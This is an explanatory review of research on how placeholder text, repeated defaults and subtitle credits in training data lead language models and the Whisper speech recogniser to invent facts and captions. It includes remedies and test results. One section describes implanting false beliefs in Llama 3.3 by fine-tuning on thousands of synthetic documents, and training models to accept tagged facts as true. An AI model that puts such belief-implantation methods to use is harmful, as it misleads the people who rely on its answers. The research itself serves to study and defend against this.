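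Kalai and Vempala make four main assumptions: each document contains at most one fact, all facts in the training data are true, falsehoods far outnumber facts, and no unseen statement looks more likely to be true than any other. The follow-up *Innovation* (2026) explains the last assumption to mean that the model has no reliable signal of truth beyond its corpus. This excludes arithmetic, for example, because a model can learn the rules and apply them to new sums. The proof also assumes that documents are drawn independently at random from an unchanging world and that the model writes without a prompt.

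Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Suppose a corpus has a million true statements of village populations, 800,000 of them about villages mentioned only once, and each population could be any of 7,000 values. By their formula, a perfectly calibrated model would give false answers to at least 68% of questions about villages drawn from the same source. They also describe an efficient method with an error rate close to this minimum.

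However, stub pages don't fit the assumption of independent draws well. Lsjbot wrote one article per database row, so a complete set of its village pages would mention every village once. *M* would then be 100%, even though there would be no unseen villages left to invent. The bound is more useful for facts that reach the web haphazardly, such as birthdays in obituaries.

Simulations agree with the theory when its assumptions hold. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases by making the model less calibrated. This suggests that removing every duplicate may increase hallucination. However, the corpus had only about 5,000 examples, and repeating a specimen record would also make the model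 more likely to learn it.

The claim that language models "must hallucinate" applies only to calibrated models. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" never invents anything, but it predicts ordinary text poorly. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a model that systematically gives some group of statements too much or too little probability could lower its penalty by rescaling those probabilities. Later training can make models less calibrated. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning.

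### Why the bound does not cover repeated falsehoods

The bound concerns statements that are missing from the training data, so it does not cover a false default repeated on thousands of pages, which is easy to learn. The proof also assumes that everything in the data is true, so a copied default would count as a fact. If a corpus repeats one village's false population of 100 on many pages, a calibrated model will reproduce it, and this will not count as an error under the theorem.

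Kalai and Vempala note that their result would hold without the assumption that the training data is true. The bound would still be a minimum for invented statements, and errors copied from the data would add to it.

They also found no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts it has seen several times. Real academic references usually appear on many pages, so they blame invented ones on other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. The phantom Van der Geer reference also appears on many pages, though it is false, so a model that reproduced it would have learned its training text well.

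Kalai and colleagues list copied errors under "garbage in, garbage out" and do not treat them formally because they consider the mechanism self-evident. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves their theory unable to predict how often a value must be repeated before a model adopts it.

### Tests that reward guessing

Further training after pretraining could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong or blank one earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is never worse than leaving a blank.

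If the answer key came from the same table as the stubs, a model that always gave the village default of 100 would do well under this scoring. It would earn 0.3 points per question without having learned anything about any village.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and deducting *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if *p*, the probability that the guess is right, is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point. Always answering 100 would then earn 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points per question, so the model should abstain.

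Penalizing wrong answers is a sensible change, but it would not stop a model from guessing a very common default value. If 60% of the answer key held the value 100, the model would still gain an average of 0.2 points per question by guessing it. The penalty only discourages guesses that disagree with the key, so someone still has to check the key for placeholders.

The argument about incentives explains why developers who want high scores might end up with models that guess, but it does not measure how much of the guessing comes from scoring. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise identical models trained under each scoring rule.

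### Experiments on invented people

It is hard to know how often a particular fact appears in a real training corpus, so researchers train models on templated biographies of invented people. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested how the wording of the biographies affects which questions a model can later answer. They trained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about some of the people, and then tested them on questions about the others.

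Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when trained on one fixed biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on five reworded versions per person with the sentences shuffled. Repeating a person's full name in place of pronouns also improved accuracy. Shuffling the sentences of a single version without rewording them lowered it.

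A model can therefore memorise a text without being able to use the facts in it. This is a disadvantage of stubs, because a bot writes each village's population in one sentence with one wording. The model gets thousands of examples of the format but little help in learning any particular value. The experiment was more favourable in one respect, because the biographies all covered the same six types of fact and each person appeared many times in the training data. Many stubs, by contrast, appear only once in a deduplicated corpus.

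Mixing the questions into the first round of training also worked. The model answered over 85% correctly, even for people with a single fixed biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass a test, because the model learns facts from the questions first. Developers can do this with benchmark questions, but they cannot write questions about every village described on the web.

Zucchet and colleagues tracked what a similar model learns over time. Their model had 44 million parameters, and they tested it on biographies of familiar people in new wording, so it could not succeed by repeating memorised sentences. They found three phases:

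- The model first learned how common each slot value was overall, without linking values to people. Its penalty fell to the entropy of the slots, which would be 9.8 bits for the villages.
- The penalty then stopped falling for a while. This plateau was longer when there were more people, and its length was nearly proportional to their number.
- Finally, the model began to recall which values belonged to which people.

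A default value is part of the overall mix, so this order suggests that a model would learn that many villages have a population of 100 long before it learned any one village's population. If training stopped during the plateau, the village example would describe the model well.

In the third phase, the model began to give confident wrong values for unfamiliar people instead of falling back on the overall mix, so its penalty for them rose above the entropy. In the village example, the model would favour one wrong population for an unseen village, perhaps because the name resembles one in its training data. Zucchet and colleagues had no default values in their data, so it is unclear whether a default with a 30% share would still dominate at this stage.

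The plateau was shorter when the model encountered some people much more often than others. Zucchet and colleagues think the model develops a general mechanism for looking up facts by name, and that a few frequent names are enough to train it. But the model was then slower to learn about rare people. Real text is similarly uneven, with many pages about Paris and a single stub about Abadabad, so a model may learn how to look up a village's population well before it learns most of the populations.

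Adding the missing facts later is difficult too. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred training steps, before it learned much about the new ones. Mixing in the old biographies helped only partly.

These experiments provide good causal evidence because the researchers controlled every fact. Their main weakness is that the models were small and trained almost entirely on biographies. The biographies also never listed a birthplace or employer as unknown, so the models had no examples of abstention.

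### Sentence patterns that trigger answers

A model can also learn to associate the grammatical pattern of a question with a type of answer. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" The two questions have the same parts of speech in the same order.

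To study this, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo series, on 21,606 examples. They divided the facts into four groups, about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each group its own sentence patterns. They changed the sentences in various ways and recorded how often the model still gave the answer from training. The table shows their results for the version with 7 billion parameters. The example questions illustrate each change, but the training sentences were more stilted. In the last column, the sentence used another group's pattern, such as a city's name in a pattern for music genres.

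| Change to the sentence | Example | Usual pattern | Pattern from another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 92% | 51% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 91% | 43% |
| Opposites | Where is Paris undefined? | 90% | 49% |
| Rephrasing | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 75% | 63% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 22% | 27% |

The most worrying result is the 90% score for opposites. A model that used the meaning of "Where is Paris undefined?" should not answer "France", but this model did so almost as often as for the original question. Switching to another group's pattern cut the score by about 40 points even when the sentence made sense, so the model was relying on more than a memorized link between Paris and France.

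The results for random words are much weaker than the Paris example suggests. The model gave the trained answer only 22% of the time, and slightly more often with a pattern from another group. If the pattern were responsible, the usual pattern should have produced a higher score. A simpler explanation for these answers is that the name "Paris" alone sometimes produced "France". The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, gave the trained answer to only 13% of such questions.

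Results are less consistent for models without this special training. On a set of prompts for judging the mood of social media posts, the ordinary 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 85% with synonyms and 15% with random words. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with synonyms and 83% with random words, which is hard to explain by any simple rule about patterns.

The study by Shaib and colleagues suggests that if a type of fact always appears in one sentence pattern during training, the pattern can become a cue for the model to give an answer, even when the words no longer call for one. But the researchers asked about subjects that had real answers in the training data, so they did not test whether a familiar pattern makes a model invent an answer for an unknown subject.

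### Junk data and source tags

Placeholders would do less harm if a model could recognise unreliable text during training. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) tested a simple way to help it do so. Allen-Zhu and Li again used invented biographies, but only an eighth of the training text described people the model was supposed to learn about. The rest was junk biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared so rarely that the model could learn almost nothing about them.

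The junk greatly slowed the learning of useful facts. After 100 exposures to each fact, the model had stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than a model trained without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it had stored 1.3 times less than the model trained without junk had after 100.

When junk still made up seven-eighths of the text but described only 1,000 people over and over, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without junk. By this measure, RedPajama's 213,900 identical plant records are close to harmless, while a huge batch of stubs with a different value on each page is more damaging. MinHash deduplication easily removes the identical records but misses most short stubs.

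The experiment measured only how much useful knowledge the model stored. Repeating a false value many times might leave the rest of the model's knowledge intact, but the model would presumably learn the false value.

Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography. After 100 exposures, the model still stored half as much as it did without junk, and after 300 exposures it stored just as much. The model learned to prioritize storing the text after the token without being given the token's meaning.

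They suggest adding a web domain, such as wikipedia.org, to the start of each page in a real corpus. This would take little work for a corpus like FineWeb, which already stores each page's address in a separate field. If developers used the full address instead, the model would also get the "sample-page" in a WordPress address. But a domain doesn't reliably identify placeholder text, because real and sample records often appear on the same site. A real software company's manual, for example, may describe its actual products and an invented customer on the same page.

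In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether a model can learn to trust one source over another. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about those people. The training data also included statements about whom each alias stood for, each starting with one of two meaningless six-letter tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did.

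The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers. All the statements were correct, so the tag was the only hint about reliability. When the model later answered questions, it used statements with the reliable tag more. The effect was small but statistically clear across 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models.

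When asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on statements with a new tag than on those with the reliable first tag. This does not fit the idea that it had learned to rely on the first tag, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain it. The model may have learned to discount the second tag more than it learned to rely on the first. The effect also depended on word order and vanished if the alias came after the real name.

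This kind of learning requires evidence elsewhere in the data that the tagged statements are wrong, and such evidence rarely exists for placeholder text. No other page contradicts the claim that the XYZ Doohickey Company dates from 1971, because no other page mentions the company. A model is therefore unlikely to learn that text near the words "sample page" is unreliable, unless it can infer this from what the words mean.

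### Training on text labelled as false

Large models can often work it out when asked, but that does not necessarily affect what they learn. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For each fact, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which the fact was true. They fine-tuned Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages from C4. One of the 24 false facts was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

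This usually worked. Llama gave the false temperature when asked about baking, used it in code for a smart oven, and often defended its answers when another model argued against them. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues then added a warning to the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and had been put in the training data to make models believe something false. Another version also listed the false parts. Both warnings reduced belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones. Even the warning "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan" made little difference. When the researchers asked Llama whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily spotted the warnings and recognised that the content was false.

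This is a problem for specimen records, which people design to be plausible. The WordPress page is also described only as an example, which is much milder than calling its content false. However, this doesn't show that labels are useless in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model on thousands of documents about one false fact, whereas a pretraining corpus contains a few labelled specimens among billions of other pages.

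In their experiments, a model usually learned the false facts after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. A single forgotten sample page would have no comparable effect, but a popular template that appears on thousands of sites might.

When the 40,000 documents were paraphrases of a single text, the model still gave the false answer to direct questions, but it was less likely to apply that answer in other tasks than when the documents were varied. This agrees with the biography experiments. A template repeated with minor changes could therefore teach a model to recite a false value with little effect on how it does other tasks.

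Placeholders also appeared in this experiment by accident. The model that wrote the documents sometimes left "[Name Here]" in them, and a revision step was added partly to remove such signs of artificial text. After one round of revision, the documents taught the false facts more effectively. Revision also improved the documents in other ways, so removing the placeholders may have contributed little, particularly since the original Llama rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic and still learned from them.

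One approach did prevent the model from treating the false facts as true. The researchers replaced the documents with conversations, each beginning with an instruction to pretend that a false set of facts was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model answered truthfully. They attribute this to the model learning the false facts only as part of a role, without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same kind of instruction at the top of a document was less effective, although it worked for the absurd claims. Converting sample pages in a web corpus into role-play conversations is hardly practical, and anyone who could identify those pages could delete them instead.

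Labels can also be trained to have the opposite effect. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on documents about many false facts, with each fact in a special tag at the top of its documents, so that the model would learn to treat anything in the tag as established knowledge. After one round of fine-tuning, putting a new false fact in the tag worked nearly as well on some tests as training the model on that fact separately, though it fell short on others. Belief in the tagged facts kept rising as the model was trained on more of them. A label's effect therefore depends on how the model has seen it used, and its dictionary meaning may not be enough.

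### The invented disease

An experiment with an invented eye condition, bixonimania, appears to show that falsehoods passed from training data into chatbots' answers even though they were labelled as false. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, mentioned the condition in blog posts and described it in preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed. She explained the experiment in an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

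The paper was clearly marked as fake. Its lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", his university and its city do not exist, and the methods section includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up." The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Several chatbots still suggested the condition to users, and a peer-reviewed article cited it as real.

When Osmanovic Thunström described red eyelids, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen and blue light. Such leading questions would bring up the invented papers in a web search, and they would also make a model that had learned the name in training more likely to produce it.

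Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl and believes the false information entered the models through their training data, though she acknowledges that chatbots now also take in information from the internet in real time. Such retrieval is the likelier explanation. She says she noticed "immediately" that the systems had picked up the posts and preprints, which is probably too fast for training. She also published very little, whereas Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of documents per false fact.

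Neither point rules out training, because large models sometimes memorise rare text and Slocum and colleagues studied only fine-tuning. The interview does not mention a test with web search switched off.

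## Speech recognisers that write captions over silence

Speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text, usually have only the audio and their own parameters to work from, so it is easier to tell what they learned in training than it is with a chatbot that can search the web. Recordings without speech make an unusually clean test. The correct transcript is empty, so any words in the output are invented, and nobody has to check facts to know that. Some of the wording is also easy to trace. Whisper, a free recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, sometimes transcribes silence or street noise as "Thanks for watching" or as a credit for a group of subtitlers.

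### From sound to text

Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and converts each one into a spectrogram, which records how strong the sound is in each of 80 frequency bands (128 in the latest large version) every hundredth of a second. An encoder turns the spectrogram into lists of numbers that represent the sound, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time, using those numbers and the text so far. The decoder is in effect a language model that also receives sound, so when the sound carries little information, the output depends mostly on which text was common in training.

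OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts on the internet (Radford, Kim et al., 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The researchers cut the audio into 30-second segments and paired each with the part of the transcript that fell within it. If a video ends with half a minute of music while the subtitles show a credit, the music is paired with the credit, and the model reduces its training penalty by learning to write a credit when it receives music.

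Radford and colleagues filtered out transcripts that looked machine-made, such as those entirely in capitals or without commas. They also removed near-duplicates and transcripts whose language did not match the audio, and manually inspected sources with high error rates. A credit at the end of a careful human transcript could pass all of these checks, and may even be a sign that a person made the transcript.

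Credits, adverts and similar lines are rare in subtitles as a whole. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test based on film subtitles, removed 6,594 of them from 8,133,088 entries, or 0.08%. The collection covers 1,012 films in six languages, so this is still about one entry per film in each language. If these entries mostly appear over opening or closing music, they make up a much larger share of the subtitles shown when no one is speaking.

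OpenAI trained Whisper on a sample of the audio segments that contained no speech, with a special no-speech marker as the correct output. When Whisper runs, the software reads the probability of this marker but produces a transcript anyway. It then discards the transcript if the marker's probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the transcript's tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. A phrase to which the model gives a high probability is therefore kept, even when the marker's probability is also high. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that invented text often has a high probability while the no-speech marker has a low one.

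### Stock phrases over noise

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) published the largest collection of these invented captions in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 files of silence, noise and everyday sounds, after removing music and anything tagged as containing a voice. Whisper wrote words or numbers for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. Two phrases made up about 35% of these transcripts.

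| Invented transcript | Share of all invented transcripts |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| subtitles by the amara org community | 0.46% |
| hello everyone welcome to my channel | 0.02% |

The subtitle credit is rare, at roughly 560 files, but it is the best evidence in the table. People often say "thank you", and video presenters say "thanks for watching", so Whisper could have learned both from accurate transcripts. But hardly anyone reads a subtitle credit aloud, so Whisper must have learned it from transcripts containing words that nobody spoke.

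The particular sound has little influence on the words Whisper invents. Barański and colleagues cut or repeated 200 of the files to fixed lengths, and fewer than a third of the resulting inventions matched what Whisper had written for the original file. They also added silence or sounds to clips of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. When they added silence, 67.5% of the errors they detected included a phrase from their list of common inventions, compared with 21.6% when they added sounds. This resembles the invented village, where the most common value becomes the answer when nothing else is known.

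Published hallucination rates for the same model vary widely because researchers measure them differently. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a set of 8,732 street recordings. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76.08% after applying Whisper's no-speech threshold. Some researchers also count a lone full stop as output and others don't, so a rate from one paper is a poor baseline for judging a remedy in another.

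### Recordings of real people

Invented captions also get into transcripts of real speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of interviews with people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. They ran it twice in April and May 2023, looked for extra text that differed between the runs, and checked the results by hand. About 1.4% of the transcripts contained invented text. In one, a speaker retelling a fairy tale said "Cinderella danced with the prince and...", and Whisper added "Thank you for watching!"

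Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the inventions harmful. Some described violence, and others made up names or illnesses. About 8% fell under "false authority", which includes thanking viewers and directing them to websites. This figure may be too low, because the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs, and stock phrases are the most likely to repeat.

Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of the comparison group. People with aphasia pause more, and their recordings had no voice for 41% of their length on average, compared with 15% for the comparison group. Recordings with a larger share of non-vocal time were more likely to contain invented text, even after controlling for aphasia. But the difference was modest, as recordings with invented text were 29% non-vocal and the rest were 26%.

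Speech recognition services from five other companies invented no comparable text on the 187 recordings where Whisper had done so. But the researchers had selected those recordings because Whisper invented text on them, so this does not show that the other services never do. By December 2023, Whisper invented text on only 12 of the 187.

Longer recordings give Whisper more chances to invent text. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 whole conversations, one of which ended with a German subtitle credit. In October 2024, more than a dozen engineers and researchers described similar inventions to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Fortune (2024).

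### Silence paired with spoken phrases

The obvious remedy is to train Whisper on silent clips with empty transcripts. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) measured how this affects the transcription of both silence and real speech. The table shows the share of clips for which each version produced words, then the share of stock phrases it transcribed when they were actually spoken. "Malaysian turbo" is a version another group fine-tuned on Malay speech and a large amount of non-speech audio.

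| Test | Clips | Large-v2 | Large-v3 | Turbo | Malaysian turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words over silence | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% | 16.7% |
| Words over music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 31.0% |
| Words over other sound | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 6,267 | 63.6% | 69.8% | 68.0% | 41.1% |

The Malaysian version is by far the least likely to write captions over silence, but it also misses the most speech. It wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which someone repeated a word or phrase. Zolkepli concludes that it had learned to write less in general rather than to recognise silence. The table alone cannot prove this, because the version also differs from the others in its Malay training.

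Zolkepli therefore ran a controlled comparison, first merging four public lists of Whisper's hallucinations into 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. Zolkepli then dropped the phrases that had occurred only once and used speech synthesis to record the rest, pairing each recording with its correct transcript. The training set then contained both silence with an empty transcript and recordings in which a voice actually says "thank you for watching".

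Zolkepli fine-tuned large-v3 with 33 different settings, using each setting once on each of two training sets. The first set had 36,183 clips, 77% of them with empty transcripts and the rest mostly Malay speech. The second had the same clips plus 22,845 clips of the spoken phrases. Adding these clips reduced invented words on real recordings without voices in 31 of the 33 pairs and improved recovery of spoken phrases in 32.

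None of the 33 models trained without the spoken phrases recovered more than 60.2% of them, compared with 69.8% for the original Whisper. Of these models, 28 still wrote words on over 90% of the real recordings. The model that wrote words on the fewest recordings, 7.1%, recovered only 29.2% of the spoken phrases.

| Model | Words over silence | Words over real voice-free audio | Spoken phrases recovered |
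|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 61.9% | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Best model with spoken phrases | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% |
| Same settings without them | not given | 15.0% | 51.1% |

The silence result, a fall from 26 failures to one, rests on only 42 clips. The real recordings are a harder test, and the best model still invented words on nearly half of them. The original model's 99.9% failure rate is high partly because Zolkepli had searched for recordings on which Whisper fails. This selection does not affect the comparison between the fine-tuned pairs, which were tested on the same recordings.

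Adding the phrases also changed the balance of the training set, cutting the share of empty transcripts from 77% to 47%. Zolkepli considers this part of how the remedy works. Because of this change, the experiment cannot show whether the stock phrases were needed or whether 22,845 clips of any short speech would have worked as well. The test phrases came from the same synthetic collection as the training phrases, which probably made them easier to recover.

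The remedy makes transcription less accurate in languages other than English, and a developer who tested only in English would miss most of the damage. On a test in 58 languages, the best model's average character error rate rose from 0.305 to 0.398, while its word error rate on English audiobooks rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%.

### Blocklists, voice detectors and changes inside the model

Many developers leave Whisper unchanged and filter its output or input. A blocklist deletes known stock phrases from the transcript, and a voice detector removes stretches without speech before Whisper receives the audio. Barański and colleagues compared the two on speech with noises added before or after it. Without any filter, the word error rate was 104.8%. The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. It fell to 17.1% with a blocklist and a program that removes repeated text, to 8.0%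 with the voice detector Silero, and to 6.5% with all three.

Barański and colleagues left "thank you", the most common invented phrase, off their blocklist because people say it so often that filtering it would also delete real speech. The list does include "thanks for watching", so the filter would delete that phrase even from a video in which the presenter says it.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested more remedies on three sets of recordings without speech, and used English audiobooks to measure how much the remedies harmed the transcription of real speech. Their own method, projection, compares the decoder's internal numbers on non-speech clips that produce text with those on clips that don't, then subtracts the pattern that distinguishes them. The gated version does this only when Whisper gives the no-speech marker a probability of at least 5%.

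| Remedy | Text over non-speech, average | Word error rate on clear speech | Speech clips rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 4.06% | 0.04% |
| Blocklist | 44.1% | not given | not given |
| Lower no-speech threshold | 46.0% | 4.15% | 0.08% |
| Voice detector | 5.2% | 2.67% | 0% |
| Gated projection | 4.1% | 6.17% | 2.86% |
| Projection on every clip | 0.9% | 12.95% | 10.50% |

The blocklist did much worse here than in the Polish team's test, partly because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built theirs from only 1,200 clips. The voice detector seems the best choice for most users, since it removes nearly as much invented text as gated projection and improved speech recognition. But Wang and colleagues note that Silero correctly classified only 61% of clips in one set of environmental sounds.

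Other researchers change the model itself. Wang and colleagues found that three of the 20 attention heads in Whisper's decoder contributed most to the invented text. These heads determine which earlier text the decoder uses. The team fine-tuned only those three on 105 hours of noise with empty transcripts. The share of street-noise clips given text fell from 99.97% to 15.51%, while the word error rate on clear speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When they fine-tuned the whole decoder on the same noise, that share fell to 0.01%, but the word error rate rose to 100%.

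The three-head result may be consistent with Zolkepli's finding that silent examples suppress real speech. Most of Zolkepli's models without spoken phrases also kept their accuracy on audiobooks while losing short phrases, and Wang and colleagues did not test short phrases separately.

Aparin and colleagues adjusted features inside the encoder without retraining, which cut large-v3's rate of invented text on their non-speech test from 86.88% to 27.33%. The encoder therefore contains usable information about which sounds will lead to invented text. A fine-tuned version described in *CrisperWhisper* (2024) invented no harmful text on the recordings that Koenecke and colleagues had flagged, although its output was repetitive on ten of them.

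### Why it writes captions, and why it writes anything

Two things probably explain the text that Whisper writes when nobody is speaking. Some of the wording comes from captions in its training data, and a shortage of examples with an empty transcript helps to explain why it writes anything at all. A version of Whisper trained without subtitle credits might therefore still transcribe the sound of a jackhammer as "so".

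The credits are strong evidence for the first cause. An early version of Whisper also supports it, because the model often guessed speakers' names and was almost always wrong. Radford and colleagues explain that many training transcripts included the speaker's name, which 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals. The name was in effect a slot in the transcript's format, and the model filled it even when the audio didn't reveal the name. They then fine-tuned Whisper briefly on transcripts without speaker names, and the guessing stopped. They give no figures, but this is the closest anyone has come to testing the first cause by changing the training text.

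Captions do not explain all the wording. About 13% of the inventions are phrases in the earlier table that clearly come from videos or subtitles. In Wang and colleagues' test, the most common output was "so", which Whisper wrote for 55.2% of the street recordings. Koenecke and colleagues connect the video phrases to reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube, but those reports concern training data for GPT-4, not Whisper.

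The best evidence for the second cause is that training on empty transcripts can make Whisper write much less text when nobody is speaking, as it did in the three-head experiment. This does not prove that a lack of such examples created the problem, and most of Zolkepli's models still often wrote text over non-speech audio despite a training set that was 77% empty. The decoder's design probably matters too. Wang and colleagues also tested a recogniser without a Whisper-style decoder, and it wrote text for only 13.52% of the street recordings, but its training data also differed.

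The National Library of Sweden tried to prevent the problem during training. In *Swedish Whispers*, Vesterbacka, Rekathati and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning Whisper on about 56,500 hours of Swedish, much of it with television subtitles. They included 100 hours of non-speech with no transcript because they suspected that Whisper had been trained on too few such examples. However, they evaluated the models on ordinary speech, so their results don't show whether the added non-speech helped.

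To isolate the first cause, researchers would have to train the same recogniser twice and change only the captions. For the second training run, they could replace every credit with an invented phrase of similar length. If the second recogniser wrote that phrase over silence and the first wrote the old credits, the captions would have to be the source. Deleting the credits would not isolate the first cause, because clips of closing music would then have empty transcripts, and a lack of such examples is the second possible cause.

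*OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) describes an open collection of 3 million hours of English audio with 17 million transcripts, and recognisers with Whisper's design trained on parts of it. It also compares small models that differ only in how their training transcripts were filtered. Removing transcripts with repeated lines, for example, cut the average word error rate on short recordings from 37.2% to 22.7%. The same setup could test the substituted credits if silent clips were added to the evaluation.

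## Experiments that add or remove template text

Researchers have changed the training text of other kinds of systems and measured how the output changes, a comparison that is missing for Whisper. They have deleted stock phrases from X-ray reports, mixed wrong translations into a set of good ones, tuned a model on financial summaries, and corrected restaurant data that did not match its descriptions. Unlike a search of a finished corpus, these experiments can show that a certain kind of text causes a certain error.

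### X-ray reports that cite earlier scans

Radiologists often compare a new X-ray with an earlier one and write that the heart is "unchanged" or that fluid has increased since the last study. These statements are usually correct in the original report. But a model trained to write reports typically receives only the new image, which doesn't show what has changed or even whether an earlier scan exists. The model therefore learns to fill in the comparison like a slot in a template, without the information that belongs there.

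Much of this research uses MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays with their reports, from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) listed 18 words that often signal a comparison, such as "unchanged", "stable" and "previous", and found at least one of them in 76.3% of the reports. Some uses are harmless, such as "degenerative changes" in the spine, which describes a finding rather than a comparison.

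The clearest before-and-after result comes from *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation* (Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023). A program that searches for references to earlier scans found them in 43.0% of the reports generated by RadTex, the paper's 360-million-parameter model. The researchers then used the same program to delete every sentence with such a reference from the training reports, and retrained the model from scratch. The references fell by 99.8%, which would leave them in about one report in 1,200.

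RadTex's clinical score, which measures whether its reports mention the same conditions as the radiologists' reports, fell by 4.0% after the deletions, probably because many of the deleted sentences also described the patient's current state. In a separate test, the researchers used only the part of the model that processes images to recognise nine conditions. Its score rose slightly after the deletions, from 78.7 to 79.3 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

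The figure of 99.8% probably overstates how well the method worked. Quigley and colleagues deleted sentences containing "prior" or "compar", then measured success by searching the output for the same strings. A sample report by the final model in their paper describes the outline of the middle of the chest as "stable in appearance", which is also a comparison with an earlier scan but contains neither string. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that deleting a phrase from the training text almost eliminates it from the output, but weaker evidence that the model stopped implying that earlier scans exist.

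### Editing the reports instead of deleting sentences

Ramesh and colleagues tried to remove the comparisons and keep the findings. They first had OpenAI's GPT-3 rewrite sentences. Processing the whole collection this way would have cost an estimated $92,000, so they trained a smaller model to pick out the sentences that needed rewriting, which cut the estimate to $16,560. They also trained a model to label each token "keep" or "remove". On reports that people had edited, the labelling model matched the human deletions better than GPT-3 did, with an F1 score of 0.84 against 0.56. It was also cheaper, so Ramesh and colleagues used it on all 226,759 reports.

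The number of comparison words fell 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. The labelling model could delete words but not add any, so it sometimes left fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." It also can't properly handle a sentence like "heart size is stable", which doesn't indicate whether the heart was normal, so a doctor editing it has to look that up.

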